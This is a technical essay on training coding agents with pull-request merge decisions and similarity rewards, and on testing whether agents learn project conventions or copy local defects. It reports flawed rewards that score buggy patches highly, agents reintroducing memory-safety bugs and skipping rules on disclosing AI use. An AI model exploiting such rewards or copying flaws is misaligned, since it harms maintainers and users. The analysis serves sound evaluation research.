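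Pooled merge labels and pairwise choices can teach a model opposite conventions. Suppose that in 70% of projects, maintainers find a changelog entry a slight nuisance and merge 78% of patches with one and 80% of those without. The other 30% of projects require an entry, and their maintainers merge 80% of patches with one and 10% of those without. A classifier trained on the pooled labels scores patches with an entry at 79% and those without at 59%, so it favours the entry. Suppose the trainer instead shows maintainers both versions of each patch and asks them to choose. If they always choose the version their project is more likely to merge, 70% will choose the one without an entry, and the model will learn to leave it out.

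Pairs built from merge records give results closer to the classifier's, because maintainers who hardly care about the entry sometimes merge the version with it and sometimes the version without it. If every project in this example supplies the same number of candidate pairs, the version with the entry wins 72% of the pairs in which maintainers merged one patch and closed the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of the options from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They offer a way to detect the problem. Their models predict a range of values for each option instead of a single score, and from those ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in value that the visible features account for. They tested this on a public dataset of chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness.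 One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together.

A trainer could compare r² for merge labels from single projects with r² for the pooled labels. A lower r² for the pool would show that something about the repositories affects decisions, but differing base rates could cause it as easily as differing conventions. The comparison would also need enough labels from each project, and no one seems to have tried it on merge data.

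The context behind a merge label is on record, an advantage that Siththaranjan and colleagues could not assume. Every pull request belongs to a known repository, whose code from the time of the request is usually still available, so the trainer can include the surrounding code in the scorer's input.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

Even when a scorer isn't told which repository code comes from, it can often identify the project from import paths, file names, licence headers and the names of internal functions. P(j | c) is then close to 1 for the right repository, and the pooled optimum becomes that project's own merge rate. In the first case, a scorer that can recognise A and B will learn merge rates of 80% and 40% for one and 40% and 80% for the other.

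But a model could reach those numbers in more than one way, and an agent trained on them could adopt any of four rules. It might memorise each training project's habits, use an averaged house style, follow the code around its edit, or consider only general quality. The table shows the function name each rule would produce in A, in B, and in a project outside the training data that uses camelCase.

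| Rule | Project A | Project B | New camelCase project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised habits | snake_case | camelCase | Depends on which training project it resembles |
| Averaged house style | snake_case | snake_case | snake_case |
| Follow the surrounding code | snake_case | camelCase | camelCase |
| General quality | No preference | No preference | No preference |

A model that memorises each project's conventions and one that follows the surrounding code give identical answers in A and B, so their scores on the training projects will be the same. A single model can also use different rules in different situations. An agent might copy the naming style of the surrounding code, rely on memory for the changelog directory, and use an average style when it starts a new file with nothing nearby to copy.

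Memorising project details helps a model when a few repositories each supply many labels and the input contains clues to which repository it came from. The model can only get some details right by memorising them or looking them up. A scorer or agent that receives only one file can't tell from it that pytest keeps changelog entries in `changelog/` or that a helper called `fetch_with_retry` exists three directories away. Labels that reward these choices will teach the model to associate them with the project. The association is correct there, but the model may wrongly apply it to a project that looks similar.

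A model learns an averaged house style when it can't tell projects apart, for instance because the trainer scores patches without their surrounding code or cuts the context short. It also learns one when nearly all the projects agree, because ignoring the context then barely hurts its performance.

A model is most likely to learn to follow the surrounding code from many repositories with conflicting conventions and few labels each, because learning that one rule is then easier than memorising thousands of separate conventions. Each convention has to be visible in the input, and some of the labelled patches have to break it, so labels can't teach a format that every contributor applies automatically before submitting. Language models already tend to copy patterns from their context, as *Precedent or Intent?* found for coding agents, so training may only have to strengthen that tendency.

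Pooling helps a model learn general quality because the labels from every project favor it. If each project merges correct patches 20 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and both kinds are equally common in every project, the pooled gap is also 20 points. Local preferences that differ randomly between projects shrink in the pooled average as the number of projects grows. In the previous section's example, the project-specific weights had a standard deviation of 0.3. Their average over 100 projects of equal size has a standard deviation of 0.03.

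Project conventions cancel less well when projects contribute unequal numbers of labels. The effective number of projects is 1 / Σ π_j², where π_j is the share of labels from project j. If one project supplies half the labels and 100 others share the rest equally, the effective number is about four, and the leftover local weight has a standard deviation of 0.15. So a cap on labels per repository helps here, though it can't remove a convention that most projects share.

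The clearest signal of general quality comes from comparing pairs of patches that follow the same conventions but differ in whether they work. Merge records contain few such pairs, which is one reason to combine merge labels with rewards from tests.

### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

The best-documented method of training on projects' merge decisions treats merged patches as reference answers. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (*SWE-RL*, 2025) collected GitHub pull requests from January 2015 to August 2024 and kept only the merged ones, about 11 million after filtering. For reinforcement learning, they selected high-quality examples using heuristics, such as requiring that a pull request link to an issue reporting a bug and change program files.

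The model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the issue, the full text of the files that the real patch had changed, and some related files that the patch had not changed. The related files were added because the model had earlier been given only changed files and had learned to edit every file it received, which was always right in the training data but wrong elsewhere.

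The model then wrote its own edits. Wei and colleagues gave badly formatted answers −1 and scored the others from 0 to 1 by how closely their patches matched the merged one, using `difflib`, a standard Python library for comparing texts.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model wrote 16 answers to each issue, and GRPO made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. All 16 answers are for the same repository, so a project where high scores are easy to get has no extra influence on the model.

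GRPO would also remove the error about blank lines in the second case if the rewards were real merge decisions, but nobody submits 16 versions of each patch to a maintainer. If the rewards come from a pooled classifier instead, the classifier has already learned to rate the blank line 36 points higher, so the answers that include one will score higher than the rest. The trainer has to compare within repositories when fitting the classifier, before the agent's training begins.

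The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a high score in early 2025 for an open model of its size. Wei and colleagues reached it by sampling 500 patches per issue and using generated tests to pick one. In a simpler comparison, they gave each model the right files and had it write a single patch. The model trained with reinforcement learning repaired 34.8% of issues, and a version of Llama trained on worked examples repaired 29.6%. The original Llama repaired 16.6%, even though it was given 20 attempts and scored on the best supported one.

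Wei and colleagues also tested all three models on tasks outside software repair. Where a benchmark has two parts, the table gives both scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Original Llama 3.3 | Trained on examples | SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Write a single function | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Write code that uses libraries | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| CRUXEval | Work out a program's input or output | 60.5 / 61.9 | 68.4 / 75.1 | 71.6 / 75.5 |
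| MATH (lenient marking) | Solve mathematics problems | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | Answer general knowledge questions | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Training on merged patches did not hurt performance on these tasks and improved it on several, most clearly on reasoning about what code does. The gain in mathematics is larger under strict marking, at 10.5 points, but much of it comes from the trained model following the required answer format.

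These results are good evidence that the model learned something general, since no project's house style helps with a mathematics problem, but they don't show whether it also learned project-specific conventions. Wei and colleagues excluded SWE-bench's repositories from their training data, so habits memorised in this training can't explain the gain there. However, SWE-bench's tests check only behaviour, so a model that wrote every patch in the average style of its training projects would not be penalised for it.

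### Why similarity rewards local choices directly

A merge label rewards a local choice only if that choice changes the maintainers' decision often enough to show up in the data, whereas a similarity score rewards every choice in the merged patch, including those that no reviewer noticed.

`difflib` computes similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. Suppose the merged patch contains the line `return self.parse_header(raw)`, which has 29 characters. If the model writes `parseHeader` for the same function, 27 characters match, so the line scores 54/57, or 0.95. If it uses the right name but passes the wrong variable, `row`, 28 characters match, so the line scores 56/58, or 0.97. The line with the bug therefore scores higher than the line that would be correct in a project that used camelCase.

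A model can often match a project's names by reading the files in its prompt, so this reward may well teach it to follow the surrounding code. When a helper is defined in a file outside the prompt, the model can only guess or remember its name, so the same reward encourages memorising.

The score also penalises correct solutions that the project's developer didn't think of. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may discourage the model from exploring alternatives that work equally well. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) suggests that such alternatives are common. It found that between 43% and 68% of each agent's patches were not clones of the developers' fixes, and that many successful patches had a different structure.

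One response is to change what the reward compares. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested two rewards for training a model to repair code. One measured the textual similarity between the model's patch and the merged patch, and the other used another language model to judge whether the two patches meant the same thing. The second reward worked better. Textual similarity scores below 0.5 gave unreliable guidance, and training improved when they were set to zero. A judge of meaning should ignore most differences in naming, though it may still favour the approach the project chose.

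*CROCODIL* (2026) goes further and ignores the text altogether. Its similarity reward compares only the size of the model's edit with that of the developer's:

R = 1 / (1 + α × D_m / D_h)

D is the number of characters changed plus one, multiplied by the number of lines changed plus one, calculated separately for the model (m) and the human developer (h). The constant α sets how steep the penalty is. With α = 1, an edit as large as the developer's scores 0.5. If the developer changed 60 characters on 2 lines and the model changes 600 characters on 20 lines, the score drops to about 0.01. Smaller edits always score higher, so the reward needs a separate check that the code works. Edit size carries much less project-specific information than the text of the edit, but it still carries some, because a project that requires long docstrings will have larger developer edits to match.

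Other researchers still reward textual matches with merged code. *SWE-Edit* (2026) used GRPO and this kind of reward to train a small model that makes edits on behalf of a larger agent. The researchers split the 3,500 pull requests in its data individually into training and test sets, so the same repository could appear in both. If one did, a model that had memorised the project's habits would score as well on that repository's test pull requests as one that had learned to read the surrounding code.

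*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running tests as the main reward for resolving issues and using similarity only as a supplement. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because tests don't measure the local choices that the similarity score rewards.

### Training by imitation

Zhu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce about two million merged changes, without using a reward. A model trained this way does best by producing each kind of patch as often as it occurs among the merged ones. In the first invented case, 63% of all merged patches use snake_case, so a model that can't tell the projects apart will use it 63% of the time. If the model recognises project B, it will still use snake_case a third of the time, because a third of B's merged patches do. An agent trained on a reward would always choose the better-scoring style.

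Base rates also distort imitation, even though the data contain no closed pull requests. In the second case, half of the submitted patches have the blank line, but it appears in 65% of merged patches because Project C merges three times as many patches as D. The model will therefore learn to add it too often.

Zhu and colleagues limited this effect by keeping at most 2,000 pull requests from any repository, about 0.1% of the training set. If C and D both exceeded the cap, each would supply 2,000 merged patches, and the blank line would appear in half of the combined patches, the same share as among the submissions. They introduced the cap to stop dominant projects from skewing the data, and it should also raise the effective number of projects.

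Their model solved 30.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 17.6% for the same model without training on pull requests. It also improved on general programming tests, from 54.1% to 59.8% on HumanEval and from 29.0% to 32.6% on LiveCodeBench. Like Wei and colleagues, they excluded SWE-bench's repositories from the training data.

In one comparison, a model trained only on Python pull requests solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, where all the tasks are in Python. Adding pull requests in 11 other languages raised this to 30.6%. Java and Go projects have naming and layout habits that would look wrong in Python, so the gain probably came from something the languages share. Part of it may be finding the right file, since accuracy at that step rose from 78.5% to 80.7%.

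The format of the data mattered at least as much as its source. A comparison model trained on a similar volume of pull requests, less carefully filtered and formatted as standard diffs, fell to 47.6% on HumanEval. Whether training on merged changes helps or harms general skill therefore depends partly on details unrelated to project conventions.

### Merge decisions as a reward

All these methods learn from the text or size of merged patches. A reward based on the merge decision would also use pull requests closed without merging. These made up most of the 24.5% of raw pull requests that Zhu and colleagues flagged as unmerged or unapproved.

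*MathlibPR* (2026) is a benchmark built from Mathlib4, a library of formal mathematics. It tests whether a system can judge if a version of a pull request is ready to merge. Every version passes the project's build checks, and the system doesn't see reviewers' comments. A version counts as ready if the project accepted it, and as not ready if the contributor later revised it or the project never accepted it.

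This labelling allows a comparison of two versions of the same pull request, before and after revision. The repository, author and task are identical, so the comparison is even closer than one between two patches from the same repository. But in a single project, general quality and Mathlib's conventions always occur together, so these labels would not train a model to separate them. That would require versions from many projects.

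In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid pooling by having an agent learn from one repository at a time. The agent attempts past issues without seeing the solution, compares its patch with the accepted one, and writes down what it missed as skills for later use in that repository. These skills aren't trained into the model's weights, so training can't carry a habit from one project to another. Li, Xu and colleagues start from the claim that maintainers reject agents' patches mainly for ignoring conventions and internal functions, not for being incorrect. This claim goes further than the evidence from Peralta and colleagues, who found no visible reason for a third of the rejections they read.

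Companies may already be training coding agents on merge decisions or something similar. OpenAI said it trained Codex to match people's pull request preferences, but did not describe the reward there. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the scorer had access to the surrounding code or whether it compared patches within a project, the two design choices that matter most in the invented cases.

No published study appears to have trained a coding agent on pooled merge labels and then checked which of the four rules it learned. The invented cases assume an ideal classifier with unlimited data, but a real one starts from a language model that already has its own tendencies. The risk in the second case has more evidence behind it, because researchers have found the misleading patterns in real pull requests, though they haven't shown that a trained agent learns them. The risk in the first case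 depends on how strongly projects differ in what they reward, and without estimates of project-specific weights, nobody knows how often a pooled scorer would score the wrong style higher.

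## Testing which rule a trained agent has learned

Results on the training projects can't show which of the four rules an agent has learned, so a tester needs code on which the rules lead to different choices. Four steps provide it:

1. The held-out test runs the agent on held-out repositories, which contributed no training data.
2. The removal test deletes every example of a convention, which exposes the agent's defaults.
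3. The reversal test gives the agent two copies of a repository that differ only in one convention.
4. The defect test plants a general fault in nearby code and checks whether the agent repeats it, whatever the local style.

The table shows what an agent would do at each step if it used only one of the four rules that can fit pooled merge labels.

| Rule | Held-out repositories | Precedent removed | Convention reversed | Defect planted nearby |
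|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised habits | Fits conventions less well than in training projects | Keeps a training project's habit if it can still recognise the project | Keeps the old habit | Repeats it only if it learned that fault in training |
| Averaged house style | Fits only where the project shares the majority style | Uses the majority style | Uses the majority style | Repeats it only if most training projects had it |
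| Follow the surrounding code | Fits as well as in training projects | Falls back on its earlier defaults | Switches to the new convention | Copies it |
| General quality | Fits conventions only by chance | Falls back on its earlier defaults | Keeps its earlier defaults | Avoids it |

None of these rows describes the agent most trainers want, which would switch when the convention reverses and still avoid the defect. One agent can follow different rules for different conventions, so the tester should run the steps separately for each.

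Every step also needs to be run on the model as it was just before training on merge labels, for comparison. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether an agent that passes the reversal test learned from the labels to follow the code or already did so before.

### Splitting the data by repository

A random sample of pull requests makes a poor test set because the same project can appear in both the training and test sets, as it could in *SWE-Edit*. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) examines four datasets widely used to train detectors of security flaws and describes two kinds of leakage. One is copied code, and the other is "time travel", in which a model trains on later code and is tested on earlier code. Random splitting had even put functions from the same commit in both the training and test sets.

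Assigning whole repositories to either training or testing keeps each commit on one side, but copied code can still end up on both. A fork contains its parent's code, and many projects include files from other projects. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) retrains models that were recent at the time to measure how duplicates distort their evaluation, and concludes that developers should plan for duplication from the start. The tester can group each fork with its parent, compare the remaining repositories file by file after stripping comments and spacing, and group those that share much code. Repositories with the same owner should probably be grouped too, because teams carry their habits between projects. The tester then assigns each group to training or testing, and tests only on pull requests opened after the last training label.

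The underlying language model may still have read a public repository before any training on merge labels. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to avoid this by choosing public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse and by buying private code from start-ups. They divided 1,865 tasks by repository into public (11 repositories), held-out (12) and commercial (18) sets, with at most 100 tasks per repository. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%.

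Unfamiliar code may explain part of that drop, but the commercial tasks may also be harder, and the study can't separate the two effects. The tests check only behaviour, so the figures don't measure whether agents follow conventions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes an easy check for memorised solutions. It measures how similar each model's patch is to the reference patch, on the reasoning that a model with memorised solutions would produce a cluster of near-perfect matches. This check would miss a memorised habit, because an agent can write an original fix and still put its changelog entry in the directory it memorised.

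The precision of the held-out test depends more on the number of repositories than on the number of tasks. Suppose the share of conventions an agent follows has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across repositories. With 20 held-out repositories, the standard error of the average is at least 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, however many tasks each repository supplies. The difference between that average and the average for 20 training repositories has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the tester would miss a true drop of 10 points more often than not.

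Software researchers had the same problem with defect prediction, which uses measures such as how often a file changes to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. These models worked fairly well within one project. In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues ran 622 combinations in which a model trained on one system predicted defects in another. Only 21 of them (3.4%) scored above 75% on precision, recall and accuracy. A model trained on Firefox caught 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, but a model trained on Internet Explorer caught only 4% of Firefox's, although both are web browsers. Those models used a handful of numerical measures, so the 3.4% rate doesn't predict how coding agents would perform, but it does show that researchers could learn little about a model's performance on other projects from its score on the training projects.

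### Removing and reversing a convention

For the removal test, the tester picks a convention with at least two workable options and deletes every example of it, leaving enough code for the task to make sense. This means removing signs of the convention from neighbouring functions, tests, documentation, linter settings, instruction files and the commit history, since any of these can reveal it.

If a model has learned an averaged house style, its defaults will have shifted during training. For example, if it wrote direct error responses before training and now raises exceptions, as most of the training projects do, it has probably learned the majority style from the labels. The tester should therefore choose conventions on which the model's earlier default differs from the training majority, because the removal test can't detect a change where the two already agree.

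A tester can check for memorised habits by removing a convention from two copies of a training repository. One copy keeps the project's real name, while the other has its name, import paths and licence headers changed. If the agent uses the old convention only in the copy with the real name, it has memorised that convention.

The reversal test takes more work, because the tester has to rewrite the convention everywhere and then run the project's tests on both copies to check that they behave identically. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) provides a model, using pairs of repositories that give the same outputs for the same inputs and differ only in cleanliness, measured by the number of rule violations the code analyser SonarQube finds. To test conventions, the two copies would instead need to score equally on such an analyser and differ in a choice like snake_case or camelCase.

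The result reduces to one number for each convention:

switching rate = (share of runs using camelCase in the camelCase copy) − (share using camelCase in the snake_case copy)

The switching rate is the percentage of runs in which an agent writes camelCase in the camelCase copy of a repository, minus the percentage in the snake_case copy. An agent that always follows the surrounding code scores 100 points, and one that ignores it scores 0. For example, an agent might write camelCase in 85% of runs in the camelCase copy of a held-out repository and 10% in the snake_case copy, a switching rate of 75 points. In copies of a training repository that originally used snake_case, the same agent might write camelCase in 30% and 5% of runs, a rate of 25 points. This agent can evidently follow the surrounding code, but in a repository it was trained on, it mostly keeps to the convention it learned there.

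### Defaults and precedent in 5,625 trials

*Precedent or Intent?* ran the removal and reversal tests on four commercial agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The tests used a small task-management program built for the study in Flask, a Python framework for web services. The program had six endpoints (addresses where it answers requests), each in its own file. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and the other three did the same for projects. Each agent had to add a seventh endpoint that returns a single task.

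The researchers chose six details that a programmer could reasonably write in two ways, and wrote hidden tests that accept both. They ran each combination of agent, detail and repository version 15 times, each time in a new session.

The researchers first deleted all six endpoints and kept the data model. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents made the same choices whichever company's model they used, such as returning identifiers as numbers and writing field names in snake_case. The researchers then restored the endpoints with the opposite choice in all six files, and the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs (the two counts match by coincidence).

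In further versions, only some of the files used the alternative. The table shows how many runs out of 60 adopted it when one, two or all three task endpoints used it and the project endpoints kept the baseline.

| Detail | Baseline | Alternative | One file | Two files | Three files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number, `1` | Text, `"1"` | 13 | 49 | 60 |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 |
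| Response | Plain object | Wrapped under `data` | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| Yes/no field | `completed` | `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Missing task | Return an error directly | Raise an exception | 27 | 42 | 60 |
| Priority labels | `if`/`elif` chain | Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 |

The alternative was the agents' own default only for the priority labels. Overall, the share of runs that adopted the alternative rose from 21% with one file to 49% with two and 96% with three. When all three project endpoints used the alternative and the task endpoints used the baseline, only 13 of 360 runs (4%) adopted the alternative. One or two project files had no effect. Sonnet had the project files in its context in all 45 of the identifier runs that the researchers checked, and discussed the conflicting formats in 22, so the agents hadn't overlooked the files.

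The results also depended on which files held the alternative. GPT-6 Sol returned text identifiers in none of 15 runs when the create and update files did so, and in all 15 when the update and list files did. For Sonnet, one camelCase example in the list file led to camelCase in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other task files led to it in none. The researchers don't explain why the list file had such a large effect, but it may be because listing tasks is the existing operation most similar to returning one.

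The researchers repeated the comparison in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript, rewriting the existing endpoints to use one convention or the other. For error handling, all 945 working implementations that they could classify followed the endpoints for the same resource. New endpoints matched existing ones less consistently in whether they wrapped responses. When the existing endpoints returned plain objects, none of 207 new ones wrapped the response, but when the existing ones wrapped it, 148 of 210 did. Sonnet followed the wrapped pattern in all its runs in two of the repositories and in none of its 30 runs in the Go project. Changing the code for the other resource had no detectable effect in any of the four repositories.

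Finally, the researchers tested whether instructions could override precedent when every endpoint contradicted the target. They gave two of the agents a written rule, a code example, both, or nothing.

| Guidance | Working code that used the target, out of 60 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Code example | 38 |
| Written rule | 59 |
| Rule and example | 60 |

In a separate experiment, the rule worked 60 of 60 times in the task description and 60 of 60 times in the repository's instruction file. In the open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the count from 0 to 117 of 120. These rules named the preferred option and also stated that it took priority over the existing code. Stating only the preference might not work as well. The example failed completely for Sonnet on identifiers, perhaps because it added only one precedent against six.

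### What those trials can and can't settle

These results rule out the possibility that the agents applied an averaged house style to the six details, at least where they had consistent examples to follow. The purpose-built program doesn't test for memorised habits, because no agent could have known it beforehand. The open-source projects come closer to testing for them, since the agents followed rewritten error handling even where it contradicted the published code, but nobody knows whether the agents remembered those projects.

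The task description in the precedent trials asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as ordinary contribution guidelines do. The result of 359 of 360 therefore measures how well agents conform when asked, and they may conform less often unprompted. Claude Code and Codex also add their own instructions, which could further increase conformity.

All six choices were small and visible in a neighbouring file, unlike a distant helper or a changelog requirement. The comparison between task and project endpoints also changes both how closely the code relates to the task and where it sits in the repository, so it can't show which of them matters. Even 15 out of 15 for one combination is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

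The companies haven't disclosed enough about these models' training to link the behaviour to merge labels. Copying from context could come from the original training on text, rewards for passing tests, rewards for merged changes, or a mixture of these. Only a developer with the model versions from before and after each stage of training can tell which.

### Planting defects

The defect test checks whether an agent that follows local style will also copy local mistakes. For the export function that loses the last row of every table, the tester writes three neighbouring exporters that all loop over `range(len(rows) - 1)`, asks the agent for a fourth, and sees whether it drops the last row too. The tester should use four versions of the repository, with the exporters either correct or faulty and named in either snake_case or camelCase, so that style and defect vary independently. The tester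 scores separately whether the new exporter follows the naming style and whether it includes every row.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with security flaws. They removed the code at 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory-safety bug had once occurred, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the bug. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was more or less secure. The researchers then ran an attack known to trigger the original bug to check whether the agent had reintroduced it.

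All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a secure implementation in 91% of runs with the secure examples and 42% with the insecure ones. The average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The prompts in these runs didn't tell the agents to follow existing code, so their tendency to copy doesn't depend on the kind of prompt used in *Precedent or Intent?*. Asking for the repository's style strengthened that tendency, and the gap for individual agents then ranged from 39 to 55 points. With a warning about copying bugs or a general reminder about security, the gap ranged from 11 to 32 points.

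In a second setting, three of the agents wrote web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need for the task. Compared with having no existing applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Compared with the instruction to follow the existing style, the warning to be careful reduced both the harm from insecure applications and the benefit from secure ones. An agent guided by general quality would have kept the good patterns and dropped the bad ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning made agents rely less on existing code of both kinds.

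The agents often knew enough to avoid the mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the bug in 69.9% of cases on average, so a quiz on secure coding would overestimate how they perform in a flawed repository. When asked instead to explain the code, they cited another place with a similar flaw in 76.5% of cases. An explanation given afterwards doesn't prove what caused the choice, but these explanations are consistent with the difference between the two versions.

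Sun and colleagues found that agents copy defects, but they didn't vary style alongside security, so their results don't show whether agents would copy defects less often in an unfamiliar style. They also used public projects, and 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning traces included statements about recalling the original code.

Anyone who builds a defect test has to show that a patch can complete the task with or without the defect. *SWE-Gate* does this with two reference patches for each task. Both pass the functional test, but only one passes the test for the additional requirement. Of 644 agent patches that passed the functional tests, 221 broke the additional requirement, even though the agents had been given it in writing.

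*Needle in the Repo* (2026) uses 21 small C++ tasks to check properties such as whether an agent reuses existing code and controls dependencies. The pass rate for dependency control was 4.3%. In 64 of 483 outcomes (13.3%), the code behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. Faults like these, which behavioural tests miss, may be the most useful to plant when testing an agent trained on merge labels.

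### Benchmarks that score conventions

A developer who can't build all four steps might look to existing benchmarks. Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects and wrote a small program to check each one. They ran four models on 500 tasks and told them where to find the documentation. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

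The agents followed about 84% of the rules on language and framework style, but only 15% to 21%, depending on the agent software, of the rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of an AI tool. An agent can pick up style from neighbouring code, but not disclosure rules. Truong and colleagues attribute the high score on style to habits models acquire in their original training. Both explanations fit the results, and reversing a few style rules would show which is right.

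Truong and colleagues describe project rules as strictly specific to each project, because only 12 of the 823 rules (1.5%) had a similar rule in another project. But they measured similarity by shared words, so the same rule worded differently in two projects counts as two rules. Astropy's ban on raising Python's bare `Exception` class, for example, would make sense in many other projects. So the 1.5% is better read as the share of rules with near-identical wording than as the share that would pass the transfer test.

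Two projects in the benchmark have opposite rules for commit messages. Django requires an issue number, and Flask prohibits one. An agent that always adds the number would break Flask's rule, but this would barely change the overall score because 231 of the 500 tasks come from Django and only one comes from Flask. The benchmark's 12 projects are also among the best known in Python, which makes them poor candidates for held-out repositories.

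*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) scored agents against 1,787 design constraints that a language model extracted from the pull requests of six projects. On the part based on SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests on 70% to 76% of issues but satisfied the design constraints on 33% to 50%. Every model violated many of the same constraints, which suggests that the models share a weakness, though the study doesn't separate constraints that any project would impose from those specific to one.

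Benchmarks with unpublished tasks usually score something other than whether a patch follows project conventions. Vrdoljak and colleagues asked engineers to write 100 new tasks for 87 open-source projects, mostly based on code from August and September 2026, and kept 76 of the tasks private. They briefed the engineers with the maintainer's question, "would you merge it?", and allowed unwritten conventions to make a task harder as long as an agent could discover them in the repository. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. However, the graders mostly check behaviour through public interfaces, to avoid penalising valid alternatives, so a patch in the wrong style can still earn full marks. The models may also know the projects well, since they are public.

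*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested 11 configurations on 43 production tasks from established company repositories, and the best one delivered everything requested in only 14.0% of them. The tasks are a demanding test of how agents handle unfamiliar code, but the main score measures how much of the request an agent fulfils.

For a company's own repositories, graders that read the patch may be more practical. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generates a scoring guide for each task from the issue and the code before the change, then scores patches without running tests. The scores ranked 15 systems in much the same order as their test results did. This supports using the scores to judge whether code works, but the company would have to check scores for following conventions against maintainers' opinions.

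*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) scores repository fit separately from clarity and design, with equal weight on each. Every convention in its guide must come with evidence from a user's requirement, a written policy or consistent practice in the existing code, and the list stays empty if there is none. This prevents the grader from treating its own preferences as the project's conventions, an easy mistake for a language model that shares the agents' defaults.

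A company could apply such a guide to issues resolved after the model's training data ends. Two maintainers could blindly review some of the same patches, since a single reviewer's verdicts are noisy. The company should also run the tasks in a copy of the repository with a few conventions reversed. If the agent's code fits that copy just as well, the agent is adapting to the repository. If its code fits much worse, its existing habits happened to match the company's conventions, and it will probably do worse in a project with different ones.

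## Deciding which conventions to train in and which to supply with the task

A trainer who finds a project convention in the merge labels doesn't have to train it into the agent. A convention trained in through the reward affects the model's work on every project, while one supplied with a task affects only that task. It makes sense to start with tools that enforce a convention automatically, and to use the shared reward only for what the other methods can't handle.

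| Method | Levels of convention it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce it with a formatter or linter | Formatting and some naming | Misses whatever a program can't check |
| Write it in an instruction file | Contribution duties, preferred internal functions | The file goes out of date |
| Derive it from code and history | Internal functions, architecture and placement | Inferred rules are wrong or too broad |
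| Adapt a model to one repository | Internal functions and architecture in a large project | Habits are hard to inspect or remove |
| Leave it to the shared reward | None, only general quality and the habit of checking local practice | Common conventions pass for general rules |

### Formatters and linters

A formatter rewrites code into a fixed layout. If the agent's software runs the project's formatter after every edit, the agent doesn't need to know whether the project wraps lines at 88 or 100 characters, and reviewers never see a wrong guess. Automatic checks also seem to work better than written reminders. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents with one rules file, cites a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md files into checks that run outside the model. ContextCov reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were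 only in the prompt.

Reformatting a patch does not change its past merge label. Suppose a maintainer closed a pull request because it used tabs. If the trainer reformats the patch before the scorer reads it, the tabs disappear but the label is still 0, so the scorer learns to associate the rejection with something else in the patch. It is better to run the project's linter, with its settings from that day, on the version first submitted and leave out every pull request that fails, including those later merged. If the trainer dropped only the closed ones, every remaining patch with a linter error would have been merged, and the scorer would learn that linter errors predict acceptance.

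The trainer can then convert the remaining patches to one layout. This would remove habits like the blank line after every docstring in the earlier example, which predicted merging only because it was common in a lenient project.

A formatter can't safely rename `parseHeader`, because code elsewhere may call it. Checks can enforce only part of some other conventions. A check can require a new file in `changelog.d` but can't verify that the entry describes the change. It can also stop one module from importing another, but it can't determine where a new function belongs.

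Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested how many written instructions a program can check. They extracted 6,552 instructions from 621 versions of instruction files, all of which should have left visible evidence in a commit, and had a language model write a checking script for each. They accepted a script for 62.9% of the instructions, with a higher rate for architecture (72.5%) than for security (48.5%). But when they read 94 of the accepted scripts, only 67 checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the file as the rule. A person should therefore read each generated check before it can block a merge.

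### Written conventions in an instruction file

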